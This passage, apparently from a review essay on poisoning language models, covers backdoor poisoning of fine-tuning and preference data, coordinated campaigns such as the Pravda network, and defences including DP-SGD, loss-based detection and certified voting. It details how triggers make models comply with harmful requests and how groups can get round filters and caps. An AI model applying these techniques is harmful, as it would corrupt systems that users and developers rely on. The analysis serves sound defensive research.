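In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) also poisoned both stages, but without a trigger. They wanted a model to mention a chosen company or group more often, either favourably or unfavourably. After fine-tuning, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it further on the answer that the reward model scored highest. In most of their experiments, one round of this training at least doubled how often the model gave the answers the attacker wanted. The attack was less effective when the researchers used separate data for the reward model and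 the language model.

### The sequential poisoning study

Sanderson and colleagues varied the poison at each stage separately. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first gave every model supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals, then preference training with DPO, PPO, or DPO followed by PPO. The preference data were pairs of answers from a public harmlessness dataset that Rando and Tramèr had also used.

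The attack was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger, an ordinary-sounding phrase. In the fine-tuning data, the researchers added the trigger to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, they added it to some prompts and swapped the better and worse answers. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the poisoned preference data, then took the language model's prompts from the same data.

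The researchers tested each model on 250 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and counted how often it complied. Incoherent answers did not count as compliance, but answers that only offered to help could. They therefore also scored the answers with a clean reward model, which tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail.

Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples was enough to give the attack a success rate of more than 90 per cent after fine-tuning. Clean preference training, whether with DPO or PPO, then reduced that rate to nearly zero in all four models. The preference data did not contain the trigger, so the models must have applied what they learned about harmful requests to prompts that contained it.

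### Fine-tuning followed by DPO

When the researchers also poisoned the preference data, the backdoor came back. The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. The numbers of preference pairs are based on the assumption that the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs that Rando and Tramèr used.

| Poison in fine-tuning | Poison in preference data | Total altered | Success after DPO |
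|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180 examples) | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640 pairs) | About 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 850 pairs) | About 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22 examples) | 1% (about 425 pairs) | About 450 | 100% |
| 2% (90 examples) | 0.5% (about 210 pairs) | About 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages together to get the attacker's budget. By that measure, the second and fourth rows both have a budget of 1.5 per cent, and dividing it between the stages works better than using it all on DPO. But 1 per cent of the refusal examples is 45, while 1 per cent of the preference pairs is about 425. The divided attack therefore altered about 190 fewer examples than the attack on DPO alone and still did better, which makes the case for dividing the poison stronger than it appears in the paper's comparison.

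The attack in the last row altered about a third fewer examples than the successful one above it, and half as many preference pairs, although the paper presents its budget of 2.5 per cent as larger. Its success rate may have been lower because it put too little poison in the preference data.

The divided attack raised the final success rate modestly, because poisoning only the preference data already worked on 232 of the 250 test requests. It also reached a high success rate earlier in DPO training, which would matter if a company stopped training early.

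### Fine-tuning followed by PPO

With PPO, combining the two poisons made a much greater difference. Poisoning the fine-tuning data or the preference data alone failed, even when 5 per cent of the preference pairs (about 2,100) were poisoned. In the larger models, poisoning 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data and 5 per cent of the preference data together produced a strong backdoor. For Llama, when the preference data were also poisoned, poisoning only 0.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, or about 22 examples, was enough to make the answers clearly more harmful after the trigger.

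The smallest Qwen model did not learn the backdoor even when 10 per cent of the preference pairs were poisoned. However, a chart captioned with this model's name shows the combined attack succeeding under PPO. The caption is probably wrong, since the text and the reward scores both show no effect on this model.

Sanderson and colleagues call the two poisons "additive" with DPO and "complementary" with PPO, and leave a theoretical explanation to later work. The objective of PPO suggests one. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, the solution for an ideal learner is

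π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

where π₀ is the fine-tuned model and r is the reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a harmful one h and a refusal s. Then

odds of h after PPO = odds of h before PPO × exp( (r(x, h) − r(x, s))/β )

so fine-tuning sets the starting odds and the reward model multiplies them.

This example uses a β of 0.3, as in the experiment, but the other numbers are invented. After clean fine-tuning, the odds of a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger are 1 to 100,000, and after poisoned fine-tuning they are 9 to 1. A clean reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher, which divides the odds by about 790. A poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer 1 point higher, which multiplies them by about 28. The table shows the chance of a harmful answer after PPO.

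| | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Almost 0% | 0.03% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 1.1% | 99.6% |

Poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model achieves little, but poisoning both almost always succeeds. In practice, a poisoned reward model would have even less effect after clean fine-tuning. PPO learns only from answers that the language model itself writes, so the reward model would hardly ever have a harmful answer to reward if the language model wrote one only once in 100,000 attempts.

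DPO has the same ideal solution, but it trains directly on the harmful answers in the poisoned pairs, so the model doesn't have to produce them first. If preference poison gave the harmful answer a lead of 4 points in the example, the attack would succeed 86 per cent of the time even after clean fine-tuning, and fine-tuning poison could add only the remaining 14 percentage points. The "additive" and "complementary" patterns could therefore be the same effect at different strengths.

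This explanation might also explain the disagreement with Rando and Tramèr, whose attack on PPO worked with clean fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data in the sequential study included 4,500 examples about harmful requests, nearly all of them refusals, which may have made harmful answers rarer at the start of PPO. But the formula does not explain why the smallest model was immune. Besides having different objectives, DPO changed all of the model's parameters, while PPO trained only a small set of added ones.

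### Three stages in a row

Sanderson and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen3 8B with fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO, and poisoned 5 per cent of the reward model's data each time. When they also poisoned the fine-tuning data but left the DPO data clean, DPO largely removed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not bring it back. When they poisoned the DPO data instead of the fine-tuning data, the backdoor lasted to the end of PPO. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong backdoor.

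A clean stage between two poisoned ones can therefore prevent them from combining. In the formula, clean DPO brings the odds of a harmful answer so close to zero that they stay low even after the poisoned reward model multiplies them. The researchers did not test poisoned DPO followed by clean PPO, so it is unclear whether the DPO backdoor would have lasted without the poisoned reward model. They report these results as reward scores, which show that answers became more harmful but not how often the model complied.

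### Separate adversaries

In all the experiments described so far, one adversary poisoned every affected stage with the same trigger. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two independent adversaries who used different triggers but both wanted harmful answers. They poisoned 1 per cent of the refusal examples in Llama's fine-tuning data and either 1 per cent of its DPO pairs or 3 per cent of the pairs for the reward model.

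With DPO, answers to harmful requests had an average reward score of 1.14 without a trigger. The fine-tuning adversary's trigger lowered this to 0.44, and the DPO adversary's trigger lowered it to −5.23, a drop about nine times as large. When a prompt contained both triggers, the scores were about the same as with the DPO adversary's trigger alone. With PPO, the fine-tuning adversary's trigger had no measurable effect, and the other trigger had almost none.

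These adversaries gained little or nothing from each other, in contrast to the single adversary with one trigger. The formula gives the same result. If fine-tuning poison raises the odds of a harmful answer only after one trigger, and preference poison rewards harmful answers only after another, a prompt with only one of the triggers is affected by only one of the poisons.

The test does not measure the interaction effect directly, because it compares different triggers in one model instead of comparing a model with one adversary to a model with two. The PPO version also used less preference poison (3 per cent) than the successful single-adversary attack (5 per cent), which may partly explain why it failed. Because both adversaries wanted the same behaviour, the study doesn't show what happens when groups at different stages have opposed aims.

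### How far the "single-attacker illusion" holds

The study's main claim is that testing attackers one at a time creates a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attacker seems negligible even though they are dangerous together. This describes the PPO results in the larger models well, since each poison failed alone but the two succeeded together. It also fits the fine-tuning poison, which seemed to disappear after clean preference training but made a later attack more efficient.

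Poison in the DPO data was highly effective even on its own, with an attack success rate of 92.8 per cent when 1.5 per cent of the data was poisoned and 100 per cent when 2 per cent was.

The word "attacker" is also misleading. The large gains came from a single attacker working at two stages, but two groups could get the same result by agreeing on the trigger and target that the stages shared. For example, 22 people who each wrote one fine-tuning example could make the work of several hundred raters more effective if everyone used the same phrase. Groups that chose their triggers independently would be very unlikely to get this benefit.

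To poison both the training examples and the judgments of answers, a collective would need members among the people who do each job, and a company might recruit these from different places. Public web pages are easier to reach, so poisoning pretraining data and user feedback might be a more realistic combination. Sanderson and colleagues propose studying pretraining and post-training poison together, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The rare-character trigger of Hu and colleagues would be a good candidate, because it still worked on about a tenth of prompts after clean training, which left plenty of room for a second group to strengthen it.

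## Organised campaigns outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the poisoned text themselves and knew how much of it each model trained on. Organised groups have also tried to influence language models through the open web, but only the AI companies can see what enters their training sets. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published evidence that such a campaign changed what a large commercial model learned in training. Some campaigns have changed chatbots' answers through retrieval, which is much easier.

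### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in early January 2026, asks website owners to serve damaging data to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data are computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The only evidence that the project's members work for major US AI companies is a statement by an unnamed insider to the technology news site The Register.

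On their website, the members agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and declare that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider argued that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and called the project a weapon. Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether companies could easily remove the data. No later report appears to have settled either question.

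Published research gives reasons to doubt that such a small campaign would work. The finding that a nearly constant number of documents, about 250, is enough applies to backdoors. Poison Fountain's members want to make models worse in general, and that depends on the poison's share of the training data. To supply 0.1 per cent of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the campaign would have to get 10 billion tokens of faulty code into it. It would need fewer tokens to supply 0.1 per cent of just the code, but the model would still train on all the working code as well.

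Later training might also undo the damage. Developers can train coding models on tasks scored by whether the program works, and Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress behaviour that lowers the score.

### The Reddit campaign

The Reddit community r/poisonai began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Nobody has reported how many of them write posts.

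In June, members posted a made-up story that President Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance, also supposedly dead, bit him. One post gave Vance's age as 205. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead got an AI summary stating that he had died of rabies on 7 June. The error appears to have been corrected by August.

Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames the error on both the campaign and the AI's poor handling of several sources. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from other companies, and Dellinger lists five, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

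DuckDuckGo's false summary probably came from retrieval rather than training, although AdNews writes that the company's language model "absorbed" the story. Search summaries rely on retrieval, so a model that had never trained on a Reddit post could repeat the claim if the search supplied it. The dates also suggest retrieval, because the three models named above came out in 2025, months before anyone invented Trump's death on 7 June 2026, and the false summary was in the news by 25 June.

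Testing whether a model had learned the story would require questioning it with its search access turned off. Even if it had not learned the story, a later model might train on the posts. That model might not learn what the members hoped, because the posts contain absurd details and come from a community devoted to misleading AI. Members' different versions of the joke would also make the posts less consistent.

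One person can influence what chatbots retrieve. Security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about technology reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, this speed is strong evidence that the chatbots retrieved the article, and it provides no evidence about training.

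Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website, supposedly run by a US think tank, that published more than half a million words in nine days to make chatbots favour pro-Israel arguments. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site with money from the Israeli government. The column warns that companies keep whatever their chatbots take in and that it becomes training data. This can happen, but it isn't automatic, because companies can use separate crawlers for retrieval and training and can filter what they collect.

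### The Pravda network

The largest campaign in this debate is a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 web domains aimed at 49 countries in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The domains published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites collect material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and others, and publish no original articles, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

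The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) is the main source of the idea that the network is aimed at language models. The project's researchers examined 108 new domains and subdomains and concluded that the network's purpose "appears" to be to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic they called "LLM grooming". One reason to suspect this is that the sites have few human readers. The Decoder, a news site about AI, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

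This was a cautious inference about the network's purpose, and the American Sunlight Project said only that the articles were likely entering training data. Others have been less cautious, such as the Alliance for Securing Democracy, whose *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that major chatbots train on the network's content.

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit seemed to confirm the danger. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5 per cent of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 per cent.

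These figures don't separate training from retrieval. Sadeghi, the audit's lead author, later described grooming as publishing content at scale so that AI systems "retrieve and synthesize" it, which doesn't require training. Even if a model repeated a claim without using search, it could have learned the claim from the original article rather than the network's copy.

### Grooming or missing sources

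Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed data voids as a different explanation. A *data void* is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot connected to a search engine has to use whatever it finds. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also accused it of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false, although the breakdown reported by The Decoder lists these separately.

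In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 were not harmless either, because they presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

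| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Details found almost only on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for every type of question, so the pattern in the table supports the data-void explanation. The pattern is good evidence about retrieval. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which also suggests that the results depend heavily on how a particular product searches.

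The study is much weaker evidence about training, because a model could repeat a false claim it had learned in training without citing anything, and counting links would miss this. The chatbots' low rate of support for false claims is more relevant, but they could search the web, and good search results can correct what a model has learned.

According to the theory of collectives, any effect the network had on training should be strongest in data voids. These are obscure topics with very little signal overlap, where a small group faces hardly any competing text. The theory therefore also casts doubt on the argument that successful grooming would show up everywhere.

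A data void does not rule out a deliberate campaign either. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites research suggesting that hostile states may target such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies and translates everything. But a network that publishes enough could fill many gaps without looking for them. Pulse Z, a European news site, reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted up to 23,000 Pravda articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024.

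Other checks have produced mixed results. An informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda citations, and ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories. However, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network in both Wikipedia articles and chatbot answers. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, so the network's claims could reach a model even if its developer never crawled a Pravda site.

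Two studies from 2026 bear more directly on training. One of them, *Friend or Foe?*, compares how four models respond to ten Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine. Anyone can download the models' weights, and the models have no search engine unless someone adds one. All four were built on the same base but adapted for different language communities. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted the narratives least when questioned in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly. The mix of training text and the languages it covered mattered more than where a model came from. The study did not isolate the Pravda network's share of that text.

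*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding the Pravda network's domains from the model's training data as a precaution. The paper also notes that Russian law suppresses competing views on some topics. A model trained on ordinary Russian web pages would therefore absorb much of the state's position even if the network did not exist.

### Attack or protest

Security researchers call the people behind such campaigns attackers because the campaigns are meant to make a model behave in ways that its developer and users did not choose. Graf and colleagues, who studied poisoning through public comment sections, modelled their adversary on propaganda campaigns and networks of automated accounts. A protest group that used the same method would leave the same traces, so a developer who finds coordinated text in a dataset usually cannot tell the motive behind it.

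Graf and colleagues also expect some communities to be more exposed than others. A campaign can more easily saturate the web in a language with little online text, and developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools give an adversary more information to exploit. A protest against the largest AI companies could therefore harm small, open projects more than it harms those companies.

Researchers who study collective action say that the word "attacker" implies the system deserves defending. Karan and colleagues argue that algorithms now influence decisions such as hiring, and that people who coordinate their data can promote their own interests and hold developers accountable. They note that most security research assumes malicious intent, even though some researchers have used the same techniques to make a system's decisions fairer.

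Others defend poisoning as civil disobedience. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, summarises an article in The Conversation that places poisoning in the tradition of strikes and boycotts and compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat in 1955. The article presents poisoning as a response to a threat to creative workers' livelihoods. The comparison with Parks is imperfect because she acted openly, while poisoning works best when it goes unnoticed.

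Data poisoning is easiest to justify when people change their own data to get better treatment from a system that evaluates them, as the freelancers did in the résumé example. Poison Fountain is harder to justify because its members want to damage models that many other people use. The method alone cannot justify a campaign, since it would justify the Pravda network equally well.

Critics worry that the campaigns will harm bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". In the rabies case, the campaign misled people who had asked a simple question of a search engine that had not built the models it used. If faulty code did influence a model, programmers might copy the model's mistakes into software that other people rely on.

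Schurter (2026) reports in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* that the Reddit users wanted to draw attention to problems with AI. An absurd story that anyone can check probably does little lasting harm and exposes a real weakness. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because its content is "clearly satire". This defence doesn't cover bugs in code, which a user may not be able to spot, and it is weaker once a summary has removed the jokes and left only the false claim.

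Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies do something similar when they write web pages for chatbots to pick up. Whether people call this poisoning or a brand campaign depends on their point of view. This similarity would make it hard to ban coordinated influence in general, but it doesn't excuse false claims in either case.

Wilkowski himself objects that poisoning doesn't work as resistance. His example is Glaze, a tool that alters images to stop AI from imitating an artist's style. Researchers found that simple processing, such as resizing the image, can undo the protection. The artist has to commit to one defence, while anyone who wants to copy the work can try many ways around it. Wilkowski argues that effective resistance would have to make AI useless in important applications, and that isolated attacks lead companies to update their safeguards.

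### Testing for an effect on training

A test would first have to establish how much of a campaign's text reached the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated this for comments by replacing real comments in archived web pages with their own text. About 72 per cent of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering, which leaves about 4 in every 100. No text from automatically placed advertisements reached the training data. The number of articles a campaign publishes is therefore a poor guide to how many a model trains on. The estimates come from one open set of filters, and the researchers did not post on live sites because that could have harmed users.

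The next step would be to train one model on data that include the campaign's documents and another on the same data with an equal amount of other text in their place. Each version would need several training runs, because results vary by chance. For a commercial model, only the company has the data to do this, and training a second full-sized model would be very expensive. Outside researchers could remove text from a campaign's domains from a public dataset and compare smaller models trained with and without it. For the Pravda network, they would also have to decide whether to remove the original articles that it copied. Removing only the copies would measure what they add, while removing the originals too would measure the effect of the claims themselves.

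Outsiders could run a more limited test on a commercial model. They could write a list of harmless invented statements, publish a random half of them and wait for a model whose training data were collected later. With search turned off, they could check whether the model assigned higher probability to the published statements than to the others. The random choice would rule out the published statements being more plausible to begin with. A positive result would show that text published in this way can influence training, but a negative one could mean that filters removed the text or that there was too little of it to learn from.

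None of this would work retrospectively for the rabies story, because news outlets have since repeated it as an example of an AI error. A future model could learn the story from those articles without having trained on any of the campaign's posts. Researchers would have to test whether the model states as fact that Trump died of rabies, and compare it with a model trained on the news reports but not the posts.

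## Defences against many small contributors

A defence that stops an attack also tends to stop a protest. Researchers have mostly tested defences against a single source of poison, but several groups, or one group with many members, can weaken a defence in ways that such tests do not show.

### Limits on each contributor

The simplest defence is to cap how much training data any one person can supply. If the cooking site uses only one recipe from each cook, a group needs 100 accounts to supply 100 altered recipes. The site also loses data under the cap, most of it from its most active honest contributors.

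A cap can also raise a group's share. Suppose the site keeps only the newest recipe from each of its 2,000 cooks. If the group's 20 members submitted their altered recipes last, its share rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent. Picking one recipe per cook at random would remove most of the altered ones, but members could respond by altering every recipe they submit.

Capping each person's contributions works against one prolific person but does little against many people who each stay below the cap. In Mahloujifar and colleagues' model of partly controlled data providers, a group can offset a cap that halves how much each member can change by doubling its membership.

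One person can also get round a cap by opening many accounts, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. Identity checks, such as asking for a phone number or a passport, make each false account more expensive. These checks also put off honest contributors and require the company to store sensitive data, and they do not stop 250 real people from submitting one document each. Much of the open web has no accounts to check. A company could instead cap the number of documents from each domain, but the Pravda network already spreads its articles over 150 domains.

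### Differentially private training

Instead of limiting what people submit, a company can limit how much each example changes the model. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that one record hardly affects the outcome of a computation. Its main purpose is to stop a model from revealing personal data, but it also restricts what one poisoned record can do. A randomised training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

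Pr[ M(d) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(d′) ∈ S ] + δ

Here ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means a stricter guarantee. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. (This ε is unrelated to the classifier error in the earlier bounds.)

The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies each step of gradient descent. It computes each example's gradient, which determines how that example would move the model's parameters. It then shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, which is called *clipping*. Finally, it sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise of typical size σC in any one direction, where σ sets the noise level.

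Differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum norm C, which stops an unusual example from dominating a step, and then adds noise that hides much of what remains. But a group's examples push the model in the same direction. If a batch contains k of them, their combined push can reach kC, while the noise in that direction stays at about σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 1, a single example can at most match the noise, but ten together can be ten times as strong. Private training therefore means a group needs more members to succeed, but it doesn't make success impossible.

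*Crowding Out The Noise* supports this with a theorem and experiments. The theorem applies to a group that can see the current model and choose fresh data at every step. The success it guarantees the group increases with the group's size and decreases as σ rises. Raising the clipping threshold lets members influence the model more but also adds more noise.

The researchers then trained classifiers on résumés, handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and bank customers' records. For the résumés, they used the same model and signal as Hardt and colleagues. They tried six privacy budgets from 1 to 15 and ran each setting three times. On all four datasets, a group needed more members for near-complete success when the budget was stricter.

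Stricter privacy also makes models less accurate. The researchers conclude from their tests on photographs and résumés that privacy strict enough to hold off a sizeable group would make a firm's model uncompetitive. They did not test a model that generates text.

The protection the guarantee gives also depends on what counts as a record. If each recipe is a record, a cook with ten recipes has the influence of ten records, and the guarantee for k records weakens from ε to kε. Suppose ε is 1 and an outcome such as a working backdoor would have a 1 per cent probability without the poison. The table shows the definition's upper limit on the probability of that outcome with the poison, leaving out δ.

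| Poisoned records | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 or more | No limit |

These are worst cases, and a real group would probably need many more records. A company can strengthen the guarantee by treating everything from one contributor as a single record and clipping that person's total influence on training. A cook with 100 recipes then counts as one record, but the training needs more noise for each recipe it uses. Five cooks who work together still exceed the limit in the table, as does one person with five accounts.

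Practitioners usually pretrain without differential privacy and apply DP-SGD only in fine-tuning, because the privacy loss accumulates with every training step. Using DP-SGD this way does not limit the effect of poisoned data that contributors planted in the pretraining set.

### Detecting poisoned examples

Another approach is to find and remove the poisoned examples. Alex and colleagues (2024) tested six such defences on an image dataset that combined up to seven attacks. The defences did much worse against several attacks than against one.

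The BaDLoss defence tracks each example's *loss* during training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the example's label. Poisoned images require the model to learn a feature that ordinary images lack, so their loss may fall unusually fast or slowly. Earlier defences each assumed only one of these patterns.

BaDLoss starts with 250 examples that the defender knows to be clean. It trains a model for 30 epochs and records every example's loss after each epoch, which gives each example a list of up to 30 losses. It then measures how far each list is from the 50 most similar lists among the known clean examples. It discards the 40 per cent of examples whose lists are furthest away and trains a new model on the rest.

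The table compares BaDLoss with two older defences. It gives the average success rate of the attacks when the researchers planted them one at a time and all together.

| Defence | Photographs, one attack | Photographs, seven attacks | Traffic signs, one attack | Traffic signs, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 81% | 74% | 89% |
| Neural Cleanse | 56% | 81% | 10% | 89% |
| Spectral Signatures | 22% | 46% | 51% | 81% |
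| BaDLoss | 4% | 8% | 33% | 10% |

For each class, Neural Cleanse works out the smallest change that would make the model assign every image to that class. A change that is unusually small compared with those for the other classes suggests a backdoor. Alex and colleagues point out that if attackers target enough classes, none of them stands out. This explanation fits the photographs, where attackers targeted seven of the ten classes. It fits the traffic signs less well, because attackers targeted only six of the 43 classes and Neural Cleanse still went from very effective to useless.

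Within each class, Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the model's internal states vary most and removes the 15 per cent of examples furthest along it. Against this defence, one blended pattern succeeded 2 per cent of the time when it was the only attack on the photographs, and almost every time when the other six attacks were also present.

At least four in five of the photographs BaDLoss removed were clean, since only about 8 per cent of the full set were poisoned. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 92 to 88 per cent. Alex and colleagues warn that the method may remove too many examples of rare classes, whose losses tend to be unstable.

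A group could also evade the method by adjusting its size. In one attack on the photographs, the poisoned images were harder to learn than ordinary ones at a low poison rate and easier at a high one, so their loss might look normal at some rate in between. To use the method in pretraining, where a model may see most documents only once, a defender would have to save copies of the model during training and run the whole dataset through each copy.

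More recent defences for language models avoid following the loss over many epochs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine a single gradient for each example, taken at the layer that turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. This gradient is a large table of numbers, which one can break down into separate directions of change with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Dividing each of the 16 largest strengths by their sum gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the example's score is

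H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, possibly because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and target from them. The method looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and discards every example that scores above the low point between them.

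In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-and-answer datasets in which 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned. The method found every poisoned example from four kinds of attack, and attack success fell to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so checking 100,000 examples would take roughly 30 to 90 minutes. On one dataset, the reported scores imply that 42 to 46 per cent of the discarded examples were clean, although the model's accuracy hardly fell.

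These experiments tested one attack at a time, and every attack added the same misleading link to the answer. The method scores each example independently, so a second group should not affect the scores, but it could affect the cut-off. If one group's examples scored near 1 and another's scored in the middle, the distribution would have three peaks, and the method might classify the middle one as clean. Groups that change only their text may be even harder to detect, because their labels are truthful.

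### Voting among separately trained models

Detection can miss poisoned examples without anyone noticing. Certified defences instead prove that a given number of poisoned examples cannot change a particular answer. The standard method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' answers by vote. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can affect only one vote.

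Suppose the cooking site splits its 10,000 recipes into 100 parts of 100 and trains 100 classifiers. For a new soup recipe, 70 vote for main course, 25 for starter and 5 for dessert. In the worst case, each poisoned recipe takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. In general, k poisoned examples cannot change the answer if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

where V₁ and V₂ are the vote counts of the two most popular answers. Here the lead is 45, so no 22 recipes can change the result, but 23 could make it "starter", by 48 votes to 47. The site does not need clean data for this. If it suspects that up to 22 of its recipes are poisoned, the vote shows that the answer would have been the same without the poison.

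A group that wants one particular answer may need more poisoned recipes than one that wants any change. To get "dessert", it would have to move 33 votes, leaving 38 for dessert and 37 for main course. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) calls protection against any change *stability* and protection against a particular harmful output *validity*. In this example, the site has stability against up to 22 poisoned recipes and validity, for "dessert", against up to 32.

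Whether this guarantee holds depends only on the total number of poisoned recipes. Two groups with 20 recipes each exceed the limit of 22 even if they don't know of each other, because the limit is set for the worst case, in which they cooperate perfectly. If the site instead put all of a cook's recipes in the same part, the guarantee would hold against 22 cooks, however many recipes each had altered, but one person with 23 accounts could still exceed the limit.

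Generated text is harder to certify than a label, because changing one token changes the context for all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker solve this by having the models vote on each token before any model generates the next one. A passage's guarantee is then the weakest guarantee among its tokens. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster but usually gives a weaker guarantee.

The method was tested on an agent that chooses which software tool to use. The 50,000 training examples were split into 500 parts, and a copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, was fine-tuned on each. For half of the test cases, making the agent produce a different valid tool call would have taken at least 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data. The agent chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without fine-tuning. But on a single processor,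 an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all 500 models at once would remove the delay but would require far more hardware. Retraining only the last three layers made the system about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the typical guarantee fell from 249 poisoned examples to 163.

The guarantees were much smaller for preference training, where Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 models. For at least about 99 per cent of prompts, three poisoned examples could not force the first token of the harmful answer. With nine, the guarantee held for only 26 to 55 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Eleven poisoned examples, each in a different part of the training data, could control a majority of the 20 votes, so no guarantee can cover that many.

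Voting also helped where no guarantee applied. In another test, an attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the most vulnerable case, the attack's success rate fell from 49 per cent with one model to 6 per cent with 20. This may be partly because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned data. A majority vote also suppresses an answer that each model gives only some of the time.

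Pretraining would be much harder to protect this way. Ruling out an attack with 250 poisoned documents would require about 500 separately pretrained models. Dividing a training set of 10 trillion tokens among them would leave 20 billion tokens for each. At the ratio Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per parameter, each model would have one billion parameters and be far less capable than users expect a leading chatbot to be.

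### Repairing a poisoned model

A company that discovers poison after training can try to repair the model. Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted several similar triggers with a single target in Llama 3.2, then looked for where poisoning had changed the model's parameters most. The largest changes were in the layer that stores the token embeddings and in the *MLP layers*, which process each token's representation separately. The attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, had changed less.

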